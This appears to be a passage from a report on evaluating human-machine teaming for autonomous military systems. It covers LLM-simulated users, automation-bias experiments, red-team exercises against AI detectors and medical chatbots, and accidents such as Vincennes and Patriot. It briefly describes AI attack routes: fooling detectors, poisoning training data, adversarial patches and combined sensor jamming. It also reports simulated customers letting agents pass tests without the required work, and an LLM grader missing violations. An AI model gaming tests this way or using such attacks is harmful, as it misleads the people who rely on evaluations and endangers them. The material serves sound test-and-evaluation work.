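Other researchers have varied the partner's abilities or the way partners are generated. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) uses partners with missing abilities, such as one that can't pick up vegetables, and notes that small differences in ability can change how the pair works together. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training and compares the result with other methods in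 a study with 40 people.

Researchers in this field still use real players for their final evaluation. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) used 25 people, on the grounds that people can adapt to their partners unpredictably. These players were volunteers in short, harmless games, so the results are little evidence of how a trained sailor would behave when a gun is involved.

### Language models in the role of a person

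Overcooked players communicate only by moving. To simulate people who type orders or commanders who discuss decisions, developers increasingly use language models. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach with a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China, which 214 national-security experts played and language models simulated teams playing.

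The experts and the models broadly agreed, but they differed significantly on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. The simulated discussions were also poor because the players agreed far too readily. Describing the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' actions, so a tester who asked for a cautious commander and a reckless one might have received two that behaved alike. The models are now old, and newer ones may not share their aggression.

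More recent studies compare simulated and real customers using τ-bench and its successors, benchmarks in which an AI agent handles customers' requests by chat while following company rules. A language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 tasks, and kept the agent the same. The table compares the people with one of the models, GPT-4o.

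| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the agent look better than it was. They tended to give all the relevant details at the start, stay polite and work around the agent's mistakes, while real customers were often brief, vague or annoyed.

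Four models trained specifically to imitate people did not solve the problem. The agent succeeded less often with them than with real people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty in following complicated instructions. A lower success rate therefore does not prove that the simulated customer is more realistic.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. For American participants, simulation overestimated the agent's success on some tasks and underestimated it on others. On tasks the agent completed in 60% of runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded with people only 39% of the time. On tasks it never completed in simulation, it succeeded with people 31% of the time.

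Chance may explain part of the result for the hardest tasks. The researchers classified each task from only five simulated runs, and an agent that could complete a task three times in ten would fail all five runs about one time in six. This effect can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although each level of difficulty included only three tasks.

The simulated and real conversations had a similar number of turns and words per turn, but they failed for different reasons. Among 45 failed conversations of each kind, the customer caused 62% of the failures with real customers and 40% of those with simulated ones. Engineers who relied on the simulation would probably spend too much effort on the agent's own errors and too little on helping it recover from customers' errors.

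The match also varied between groups. Among the American participants, the average gap between simulated and real success rates was 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Navies have their own dialects and slang, so a language model may imitate one crew much better than another.

Changing the simulated customer can change how capable an agent appears. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, ran one agent on 375 tasks with seven different simulated customers, and the agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. They also found that in 24.4% of the agent's successes, the simulated customer had not followed its own instructions.

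The most common violation was volunteering information before the agent asked for it. This hardly changed the agent's success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call, so it passed without doing all the work the test was meant to require. In another case, a simulated customer said it was turning off its phone's airplane mode but never did.

Jain and Sandhu measured how well the simulated customers obeyed instructions, which is different from realism, since a real customer may well ignore instructions. A language model graded the conversations and missed some violations. Of the 54 phone-support conversations in which the customer failed to take a required action, the grader passed 23 on every criterion.

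A simulated operator might tell the boat to "watch the three trawlers north of the breakwater, stay 50 metres from their nets, and ignore any that leave the area", while the real operator might type only "watch the trawlers". The boat would never have to ask the simulated operator what she meant, so thousands of successful runs could leave its handling of vague orders untested.

### Checking a human model against people

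Developers validate a model of human behavior by comparing it with people whose data they did not use to build it. They need to decide beforehand what the model is for. A model that reproduces how long operators take to answer may be good enough for choosing an alarm but useless for studying which orders operators misunderstand.

A model may match people in one respect and fail in another, so developers should compare at several levels:

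1. They give the model situations from recorded sessions and check how well it predicts each person's next action.
2. They compare the spread of response times and errors, including how these change with workload and fatigue.
3. They run the boat with simulated and real operators under the same conditions, and compare how often it succeeds.
4. They compare the causes of the failures.

Averages can hide large errors at any of these levels. Suppose real operators catch 98% of the boat's wrong choices when the harbour is quiet and 82% when it is busy, while simulated operators catch 90% in both. If half the tests take place in each condition, both groups average 90%. But in a busy harbour, real operators miss 18% of the wrong choices and simulated ones miss only 10%.

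Seshadri and colleagues use a measure that exposes such differences. It averages the size of the gap between people and the simulation at each level of difficulty, regardless of direction, giving more weight to levels with more data. For the two harbour conditions, it gives 8 percentage points, although the overall averages are equal.

People also differ from each other, so developers need to know how much disagreement to expect. Zhou and colleagues collected conversations from three groups of people doing the same tasks. On their 100-point similarity index, the human groups scored 92.7 against each other, and the best language model scored 76.0 against them. But the behavioural part of the index compares only group averages. A simulation in which 29% of each person's messages are short would match a population in which 29% of people send only short messages and the rest send none.

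Rare behaviour is much harder to validate. Suppose operators take 9.1 seconds on average to answer an alert, with a standard deviation of 4.8 seconds. Two common statistical distributions can both match those figures exactly:

| Distribution | Answers over 20 seconds | Answers over 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, the symmetrical bell curve | 1.2% | Fewer than 1 in 10 billion |
| Lognormal, with a longer tail of slow answers | 3.3% | About 1 in 1,600 |

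A dinghy at 30 knots travels more than 600 metres in 40 seconds, so the difference matters. If the lognormal distribution is correct, testers who record 500 real answers still have about a 73% chance of seeing none that took over 40 seconds. They could probably reject the bell curve from the answers that took over 20 seconds, but other distributions may fit the data up to 20 seconds and diverge beyond that.

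Confirming that operators approve a wrong target less than once in 10,000 alerts would take about 30,000 real alerts without such a mistake, by the formula for runs without a failure. Few navies could run that many, and the main reason for using a simulation was to avoid needing them.

Developers sometimes remove the rare behaviour from the data themselves. Carroll and colleagues discarded very poor games before training their human models, roughly those in which two people scored less than one could have alone. That was reasonable for building a competent training partner, but for the boat's testers, the sessions in which operators performed terribly may be the most valuable recordings.

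A validated model of human behaviour can also become inaccurate when the system changes. Richard and colleagues treat operators' reliance on a system as a factor in its performance, and they point out that testers can judge whether that reliance is appropriate only if they know how well the system performs. If a software update makes the boat right more often, operators may check it less, and a model built on their earlier behaviour will then overestimate how often they check.

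### What imperfect models are good for

Simulated people cost much less than real ones. One of the more faithful simulated customers in Jain and Sandhu's study cost about 1.75 cents per conversation. Human participants in Seshadri and colleagues' study took around nine minutes per task, which would cost about $3 at the $19.46 an hour that Zhang and colleagues paid their players. A naval test would cost far more because it needs a trained operator, a console and a boat.

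Simulated people also allow tests that would be dangerous or impossible with real ones, such as sending a fishing crew into the line of fire or having an operator collapse at a chosen moment. Testers can also give an old and a new version of the boat's software exactly the same scripted operator, down to the timing of each command, whereas a real operator would remember the first run.

Many simulated runs can give a false impression of variety. A thousand conversations with one language model may resemble a thousand sessions with the same unusually polite sailor. Using several models helps, and Zhou and colleagues accept that agreement between them increases confidence, but the models may all share the same faults.

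Prompts that ask for more realistic behaviour have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues found that telling simulated customers to be less polite could bring the results closer to those of some groups of people. Zhou and colleagues gave a model a persona based on their findings about people. Some of its behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the gap between simulated and real success rates grew.

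How much these faults matter depends on what testers want to learn. If they are looking for failures, a simulated operator only has to do something a person might do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that individual human models needn't be accurate as long as together they cover the range of possible human behaviour. If a simulated operator makes the boat fire at the wrong craft, engineers can examine the fault even if her behaviour was atypical. But to estimate how often this will happen in service, testers need models that also match how often real people behave in each way, and the evidence so far gives little reason to trust that they do.

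A cooperative simulated operator doesn't always give an upper limit on performance, since the agent completed some tasks only with people. A boat that fails with the simulated operator may still succeed with a real person, who may notice that the boat has misunderstood and rephrase the order in a way the simulation never tries.

Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation and then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The navy could use simulated operators to compare ten console designs over 100,000 alerts, then have real operators test the best two and one that did badly. If the real operators do best with the design that did badly in simulation, the navy should also distrust the simulated ranking of the other seven.

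## Trials with real people: operators, novices and red teams

Real operators cost the navy far more than simulated ones, and a given trick will surprise each of them only once. So before trials at the patrol boat's console begin, the testers have to decide who will take part, what will happen during the session and what to record.

### Who takes part

Under American law, operational testing is meant to show how well equipment works in combat for "typical military users". *Should you Rely on That AI?*, a report on a 2021 workshop at ARLIS, a University of Maryland research laboratory, quotes this law and recommends matching the context of the test to the context of use.

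The people who are easiest to recruit are rarely typical. The contractor's engineers know the boat too well, as instructors do the procedures. A commander who has to lend six sailors for a week may send the best crew to make a good impression, or whoever the ship can most easily spare. Nobody has operated a boat like this before, so the testers have to train people to be typical operators. If the navy plans to give crews two weeks of instruction, a trial with operators who have had two months will make the boat look better than it is.

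Testers should also recruit enough people from each group that might behave differently. Suppose 10% of newly qualified operators misread the weapon mode and experienced ones never do. A trial with 15 operators, of whom 3 are newly qualified, has a 27% chance of including someone who makes this mistake. With 15 newly qualified operators, the chance is 79%.

Some trial participants should be people who don't operate the system. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that human-machine teamwork is harder to get right when it involves untrained people who don't know what the machine can do. The navy could remove the boat's gun and hire local fishermen to work nearby, telling them only what a fishing crew would normally know about the boat.

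### What the testers change during a session

The table shows how the boat's testers might create five difficult conditions.

| Condition | What the testers do | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Little training | Give half of the operators two days of instruction and the rest two weeks | Commands that the first group misuses or never uses |
| Fatigue | Have the same operators work the first and last hours of a night watch | Alerts that they answer late or approve without looking |
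| Heavy workload | Raise the traffic from five craft to thirty while headquarters asks for reports | Which task the operators drop |
| Lost communications | Cut the radio link for 40 seconds during a warning | Whether the operators know what the boat did in the meantime |
| Surprise | Make the boat label the harbour's pilot launch as a threat | Whether the operators stop the boat, and how quickly |

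Testing how operators handle surprises takes many participants, because after the first surprise most operators will be looking for the next one. Suppose 40 operators each face four surprise events in rotated order. That gives 160 results, but each event comes first for only 10 operators. Even if all 10 cope, the testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in four operators would fail if that event surprised them.

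Mistakes by the boat cause a similar problem. If the boat picks the wrong craft once in 1,000 encounters and meets 50 craft a day, an operator will see one mistake about every 20 days. Testers who have an operator for only one day must plant mistakes, but an operator who sees one every ten minutes will start checking everything. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, found that people over-relied on automation significantly more when its accuracy was constantly high than when it varied. A trial packed with mistakes will therefore probably make operators look more careful than they would be in service. The testers could instead give each operator several hours of correct choices and plant one mistake near the end, but they would get only one result from each person.

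The trial itself can be dangerous. The guidebook describes a team that applied STPA, the hazard analysis that starts from losses, to the flight test of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. Although the programme had already completed its mandatory safety reviews, the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the test procedures. Some of the rules for passing control between the person and the machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to make the handover safe may not have been safe.

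For the patrol boat, testers would presumably replace the gun with a camera or a laser that records where shots would have hit. This protects the fishermen, but every operator will know that nobody can die, a difference from combat that no trial design can fully remove.

### Measures beyond questionnaires

An operator may report that she understood and trusted the boat even though she never noticed that it had changed modes. The guidebook therefore recommends that, in addition to surveying users' opinions, testers measure situational awareness at three levels: what people perceive, what they understand about it, and what they expect to happen next.

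Testers can check an operator's understanding of the boat by freezing the simulation without warning, blanking the screens and asking which craft the boat is following, why it chose that one and what it will do if the link drops. An operator who gets the first answer right and the third one wrong knows what the boat is doing but can't predict what it will do. Freezing interrupts the work, so testers shouldn't time the operator's responses in the minutes that follow.

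Testers also need to separate good judgment from a habit of agreeing. Suppose the boat makes 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and two operators each accept 90. The first rejects the 10 wrong ones. The second rejects 10 at random, so on average she accepts 9 wrong recommendations and rejects 9 right ones. Testers can tell the two operators apart only by recording whether each recommendation was right and whether the operator accepted it.

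The most important thing to test depends on the operator's role. In the boat's third weapon mode, she selects the target, so the guidebook's advice would be to test whether the screen gives her what she needs to make an informed decision. In the fourth mode, she supervises, so testers should check whether the boat detects a problem and alerts her, and whether she then responds effectively.

The department acknowledges large gaps in these measures. The current measures rely on single-use test cases that don't account for people and machines working as partners. Reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters in a complex mission. Test instruments often don't show the machine's status and priorities clearly, and programmes have limited resources for measuring human performance.

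Measuring each operator individually can miss gaps in how a team supervises its systems. Suppose two operators share three patrol boats. Both answer every alert quickly and correctly, so their individual scores are excellent. But each believes the other is watching the third boat, so nobody is supervising its gun.

The guidebook also acknowledges that its methods assume people respond in predictable ways that generalise to other people, which may not hold under stress. Measuring more calm operators won't solve that problem. ARLIS suggests collecting data unobtrusively while people use fielded software, and holding tests within field exercises. Both would bring the evidence closer to real use but give testers less control over what happens.

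### How many people a trial needs

If a share p of users make a certain error, the chance that a trial with n participants includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The formula holds only if the testers choose participants at random and put all of them in the situation that provokes the error. The US Food and Drug Administration has long recommended at least 15 people from each distinct group of users in the final usability test of a medical device. Military samples vary widely in size. A field exercise may involve one squad, such as the eight Marines who once tried to sneak up on a detection robot. For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) surveyed 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, using a questionnaire that took about 12 minutes.

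| Participants | Error that 5% of users make | Error that 1% make | Error that 0.1% make |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the Marines) | 34% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 15 (one group of medical-device users) | 54% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% | 6% |
| 236 (the cadets) | More than 99.9% | 91% | 21% |
| 299 | More than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

Fifteen people are enough to find most of the errors that many users make. If a fifth of operators press the wrong button, a group of 15 has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. But if none of the 15 makes that error, testers can be 95% confident only that fewer than 18% of users would. A trial of this size is a reasonable, cheap way to improve a console before a larger trial, but it's weak evidence that operators will hardly ever approve the wrong target.

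The table's figures also hold only if the testers notice every error. If they miss one in five, perhaps because the operator corrects herself or the log doesn't record where she was looking, they need 373 participants instead of 299 for a 95% chance of noticing an error that 1% of users make.

Comparing two consoles often takes more people than finding a fault in one. If 10% of operators make an error with the old console and 5% with the new one, a navy needs about 430 operators on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

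Measuring response times requires fewer people, because every participant provides a useful measurement. If times have a standard deviation of 4.8 seconds and the new console saves 2 seconds, the navy needs about 90 operators on each console. It could also have the same operators use both consoles in random order. If their times on the two consoles have a correlation of 0.5, about 45 people in total would be enough. So a navy that can't recruit hundreds of operators can still learn which console is faster, though not which one leads to fewer rare and serious mistakes.

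### How people use advice from a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The choice of participants matters because some people may be more prone to this bias than others. Horowitz and Kahn tested this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024) with about 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

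Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They practised five times with feedback. In each of the next ten rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In about one round in nine, they received no advice and their first answer stood. In the other rounds, they received a recommendation and could change their answer. The survey presented the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. A random draw decided whether the advice was right.

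Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one score. According to their statistical model, people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with somewhat higher scores and fell to 16% at the top of the scale. The researchers interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

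The pattern is plausible, but the evidence for it has weaknesses. Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. With so few people at the top of the scale, the 16% depends heavily on the shape of the curve the researchers fitted.

Most participants were also bad at the task. On average they identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an AI that has supposedly been tested extensively. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Knowledge of AI did seem to help the weaker participants use advice well. Among people who had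 done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than causing one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI scores increased.

Horowitz and Kahn found evidence that military personnel perform this task differently from the general public. Three years earlier, they had defended their use of the general public by saying that they had no reason to expect a difference. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to the West Point cadets and compared them with 702 participants from the original survey who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university.

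In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of rounds and civilians in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. Using only the rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and AI background.

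The researchers suggest that military training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Only 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey, for a small amount of course credit. The 3.9% amounts to 20 rounds in which a cadet followed wrong advice, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

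Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice about as often as civilians did, in 44.4% of rounds compared with 45.1%. They treat this as a measure of algorithm aversion, the tendency to turn down an algorithm's advice despite good reason to follow it. These figures are probably much too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of rounds, so they should have had roughly 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total. The published total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the answer the cadet had already given. Cadets who kept their answers in those rounds were not rejecting the AI's advice.

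Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. The description made almost no difference to the matched civilians. If the navy tells trial operators that the boat is an experimental prototype, they may check it more carefully than crews who later receive it as approved equipment. The testers should give participants the same description of the boat that those crews will get.

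The two studies also offer guidance on choosing representative operators. Civilians are a poor substitute for military personnel, even on a simple task, and cadets may be a poor substitute for a petty officer with fifteen years at sea. Kahn and colleagues call for similar experiments with non-commissioned officers, older officers and other services. Testers should also record what participants know about AI. If Horowitz and Kahn are right, a trial with only AI specialists and complete beginners would leave out the people who rely on the machine most.

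Neither experiment covers operators who do nothing because the machine gave no warning. As Kahn and colleagues point out, their participants always gave their own answer first and could revise it only after receiving advice. The patrol boat's testers could fill this gap by sending a dinghy that the boat fails to flag towards the harbour, and counting how many operators notice it on the camera.

### People who try to make the system fail

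Ordinary participants mostly try to do the task well. Testers ask a red team to make the system fail by behaving as an enemy or a careless user might. One member could approach the patrol boat in a dinghy, hidden under fishing nets. Another could play an operator on her third night watch who approves every alert to finish her report.

A story about US Marines shows what people in such trials can think of. It appears in *Four Battlegrounds* by Paul Scharre, who heard it from Phil Root, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, engineers spent six days training a robot's detection system on Marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, eight Marines had to reach the robot and touch it without being seen, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for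 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him.

This is an anecdote that one official told an author, and its details vary a little between sources: WashU (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not reflect what AI could do by 2023. Even if Root remembered it exactly, eight successes in eight independent attempts would be consistent with a robot that detects such tricks up to 31% of the time. The attempts weren't all independent, since some Marines worked in pairs.

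Still, one somersaulting Marine is enough to prove that the robot had a blind spot. Its engineers had trained it to recognize walking people, and their recordings would not have revealed the problem because nobody in them somersaulted. The Marines may also have had an advantage over a real enemy because they had spent six days in front of the sensor.

The Pentagon has tried a much larger version of this approach on software that advises people. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office worked with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit, to test chatbots that might be used in military medicine to summarise clinical notes and give medical advice. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* reproduces the announcement. More than 200 people, including clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three popular language models. A spokesperson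 told DefenseScoop (2025) that such programmes were meant to bring in a wide range of perspectives and disciplines.

The exercise produced over 800 findings of what the announcement calls "potential vulnerabilities and biases". MeriTalk dropped the word "potential" and reported more than 800 vulnerabilities, which makes the result sound more certain than it was, because someone still has to check a clinician's suspicion that an answer is biased. The number of different problems is also unclear, because five clinicians reporting the same wrong dose might count as one finding or five.

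The 800 findings from 200 people also don't give a failure rate, because the number of conversations is unknown. If each participant had 20 conversations, there was one finding for every five conversations. If each had 200, there was one for every fifty. Even if the number were known, the rate would describe people who were trying to make the system fail, and doctors with patients waiting would ask different questions.

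An earlier exercise in the same programme, in spring 2024, offered participants a financial bounty. Bounties can attract skilled people, but paying for each finding may lead participants to report many small problems instead of spending a week on one serious failure.

Before the navy counts a report about the patrol boat as a confirmed failure, it could ask for the exact input, the boat's response, the response the red team thinks it should have given, and the result of repeating the attempt. Someone outside the red team should then merge duplicates and judge how serious each failure is. The confirmed failures can become permanent tests. Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the Pentagon planned to do something similar with the results of the medical exercise.

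### Red teams in the field

Red teams usually attack AI in conditions far more orderly than those on a battlefield. Researchers have shown that an attacker can corrupt a model's training data, fool a camera with a specially designed patch or copy a model without permission. But DARPA says nobody has practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, and the military has limited ability to assess the systems it has deployed. It concludes that these systems' operational security risks "remain largely unknown".

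DARPA set up the Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) programme to build a model red team for this purpose. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, explained in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that testers had concentrated too much on the AI model. An enemy can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors, the communication links or the data on their way to the model. Bastian said in a separate DARPA statement that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine such weaknesses. For instance, an attacker might jam the patrol boat's radar to make it rely on its cameras, then approach under a pattern that the cameras misread.

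SIGNAL Media described the plan while DARPA was still receiving proposals. The programme was to last about two years. After four months of planning, the red team would spend nine months on four exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles, improving its methods between exercises. It would then repeat the process with drones and write down the tactics that worked. The plan also included baseline measurements for both the attackers and the defenders, for comparison with later exercises.

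Such measurements can show how well an attack works once someone tries it. If the navy's red team hides in a dinghy under fishing nets and the patrol boat misses them in 18 of 20 attempts, the testers can be 95% confident that the trick works between about 68% and 99% of the time under those conditions. How often the trick will work in service also depends on how often enemies think of it, how well they carry it out and whether they believe it's worth the risk, none of which a red team can measure.

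When a red team finds no failures, the result is as hard to interpret as when an automated search finds none, but two teams working separately can roughly estimate how many failures they have missed. If the first team finds 20 failures and the second finds 15, including 10 that the first also found, the second team has found half of what the first one found. If it also found half of all the failures, there are about 30 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. This estimate is usually too low, because both teams tend to find the easy failures, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the missing ones are.

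The navy can also use the red team's discoveries in trials with ordinary operators. It could show 30 of them the dinghy with the nets during a normal watch, without warning. If 25 notice the people underneath in time, better training may be enough for the rest, but if only 2 do, the engineers probably need to change the boat.

The Department of Defense guidebook recommends that dedicated red teams continue trying to make an autonomous system fail after the military fields it. By then, software updates may have changed the system, its crews will have developed habits that no trial participant had, and enemy crews will have had months to watch it.

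## What live trials and accidents show about inputs that testing missed

Crews in combat are tired, hurried and frightened in ways that trial participants rarely are. When something goes wrong, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what the crew did second by second, because many military systems record their own data. Most of the systems in the best-known accidents were automated rather than autonomous, meaning they carried out fixed functions while people made the main decisions. Operators of autonomous systems could still make many of the same mistakes.

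| System | What it did without a person | Autonomous or automated |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis air defence on USS Vincennes (1988) and USS Gettysburg (2024) | Tracked aircraft and guided missiles after the crew had chosen a target and ordered fire | Automated, as the crews used it |
| GPS receiver and guided bomb in Afghanistan (2001) | Calculated a position, and steered to the coordinates it received | Automated |
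| Patriot air defence in Iraq (2003) | Classified aircraft and missiles, and could engage them under a crew's supervision | Highly automated, and close to an operator-supervised autonomous weapon |
| Ship controls on USS John S. McCain (2017) | Moved the rudders and set the engines as the consoles directed | Automated |
| US Navy drone boats (2025) | Steered themselves once their autonomy software was on | Autonomous |
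| Drones at Fort Irwin (2026) | Varied by model, and soldiers made limited use of autonomy | Mixed |

### A valid action in an unforeseen state

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links its radar, computers and missiles, had tracked the airliner correctly. According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily and sending only a civilian identification code. But the crew told the captain it was an F-14 fighter descending towards the ship and gaining speed.

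The F-14 label probably came from a setting that an operator failed to change. Identification equipment sends a radio query, and aircraft transponders answer with a code. On Vincennes, the identification supervisor had to set the area from which the equipment accepted answers. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian military also used, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved out to sea with the airliner, but that area stayed at the airport. Investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground there could have answered, because atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far. The supervisor saw a code that the Americans associated with Iranian F-14s and announced it.

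Selecting the airliner was a valid action, and it would have been harmless at a purely civilian airport. Testers could have reproduced the failure with two transponders and an operator who left the listening area where it was for a minute and a half. But they would have had to think of that test, and an engineer who knew the equipment well would probably have moved the listening area out of habit. The investigators recommended finding a way to make the listening area follow the selected aircraft automatically.

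A reused track number may have caused a second mistake. Vincennes first shared the airliner with other ships as track 4474, and the number then changed to 4131. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, says the captain asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots. This was true, but by then the computer had reassigned 4474 to an American jet approaching its carrier in the Gulf of Oman.

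The released text of the 1988 investigation does not include the captain's question, and the investigators ruled out a mix-up over the data link. However, they based this on their finding that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, which is a different problem from an old number being reassigned to a new aircraft. Their timeline also shows that an operator on Vincennes selected 4474 about two minutes before the captain fired. The aircraft that came up was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots, while the airliner was flying at about 360. This supports Cox's account of the reused number, though it doesn't prove that the captain asked about it.

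A test of whether the computer reuses numbers correctly would miss this problem, because the computer did reuse them correctly. The failure occurs only when a person still remembers the old number. On the patrol boat, an operator might send "follow contact 12" ten seconds after the software has dropped a trawler with that number and assigned the number to a ferry. To test this, the navy would have to let the number change while an operator was busy with something else.

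The third mistake was that the crew member serving as tactical information coordinator kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, although his screen showed it climbing. Investigators suggested that he might have confused range with altitude, or read out only the range, which others then took for the altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that stress had led him to reject information that didn't fit the attack he expected.

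Senior officers disagreed about how much this mattered. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report that the aircraft was descending might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought it was unlikely to have decided the matter for the captain, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings. If Crowe was right, a better altitude display alone would not have saved the airliner.

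The large screens that the captain and his senior officers shared couldn't show altitude in real time. The investigators recommended adding real-time altitude, and Crowe suggested a sign showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci expected the navy to modify displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

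The crew also took the lack of a reply as a sign of hostility. They broadcast repeated warnings on two distress frequencies, but investigators thought the airline pilot was probably too busy after take-off to monitor the civilian one. The investigators also found the warnings ambiguous, because a pilot who heard one couldn't easily tell it was meant for him. In the month before, American ships in the area had issued 150 such challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners, so crews had little practice in recognising an airliner that didn't answer.

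One man on Vincennes did jump up and tell the captain, correctly, that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge it. The captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, also judged that the aircraft was no threat. According to Cox, the Sides captain didn't pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes, with its superior radar, had a better picture.

Vincennes had practised against attacking aircraft and small boats before it reached the Gulf. In one exercise in the Philippines, its crew had to tell attackers from ordinary air traffic. But the ship missed two of the exercises that normally prepared crews for the region because it deployed early. The investigators recommended that some target drones in future live missile exercises fly like airliners, with civilian codes, close to simulated attackers. A crew would then pass part of the exercise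 by holding fire, which it can't do if every target is hostile.

### An identification failure that the crew doesn't notice

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that he believed was targeting him, but no one was killed.

A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet was descending on its way back to base and did not answer the identification query. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in what they thought was self-defence. The software's criteria for such missiles covered many types from around the world rather than only those Iraq might have used, so a friendly jet was more likely to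 match them.

The Tornado's pilot was flying normally, so his input to the Patriot system was correct. Testers could have included this input by flying a friendly jet with its transponder switched off towards a battery. A test with a working transponder would have shown only that the battery could recognise friendly aircraft that were transmitting their identity.

The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. More control helps only if operators have other information to check the software against, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had very little. Experiments on automation bias suggest that some of the crew would have followed the software even with more information.

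More than twenty years later, a ship from a much more experienced fleet made a similar mistake. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The cruiser fired at a second jet about a minute later, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* explains that the ship's crew had mistaken the jets for cruise missiles like those that the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group, had just fired at the fleet.

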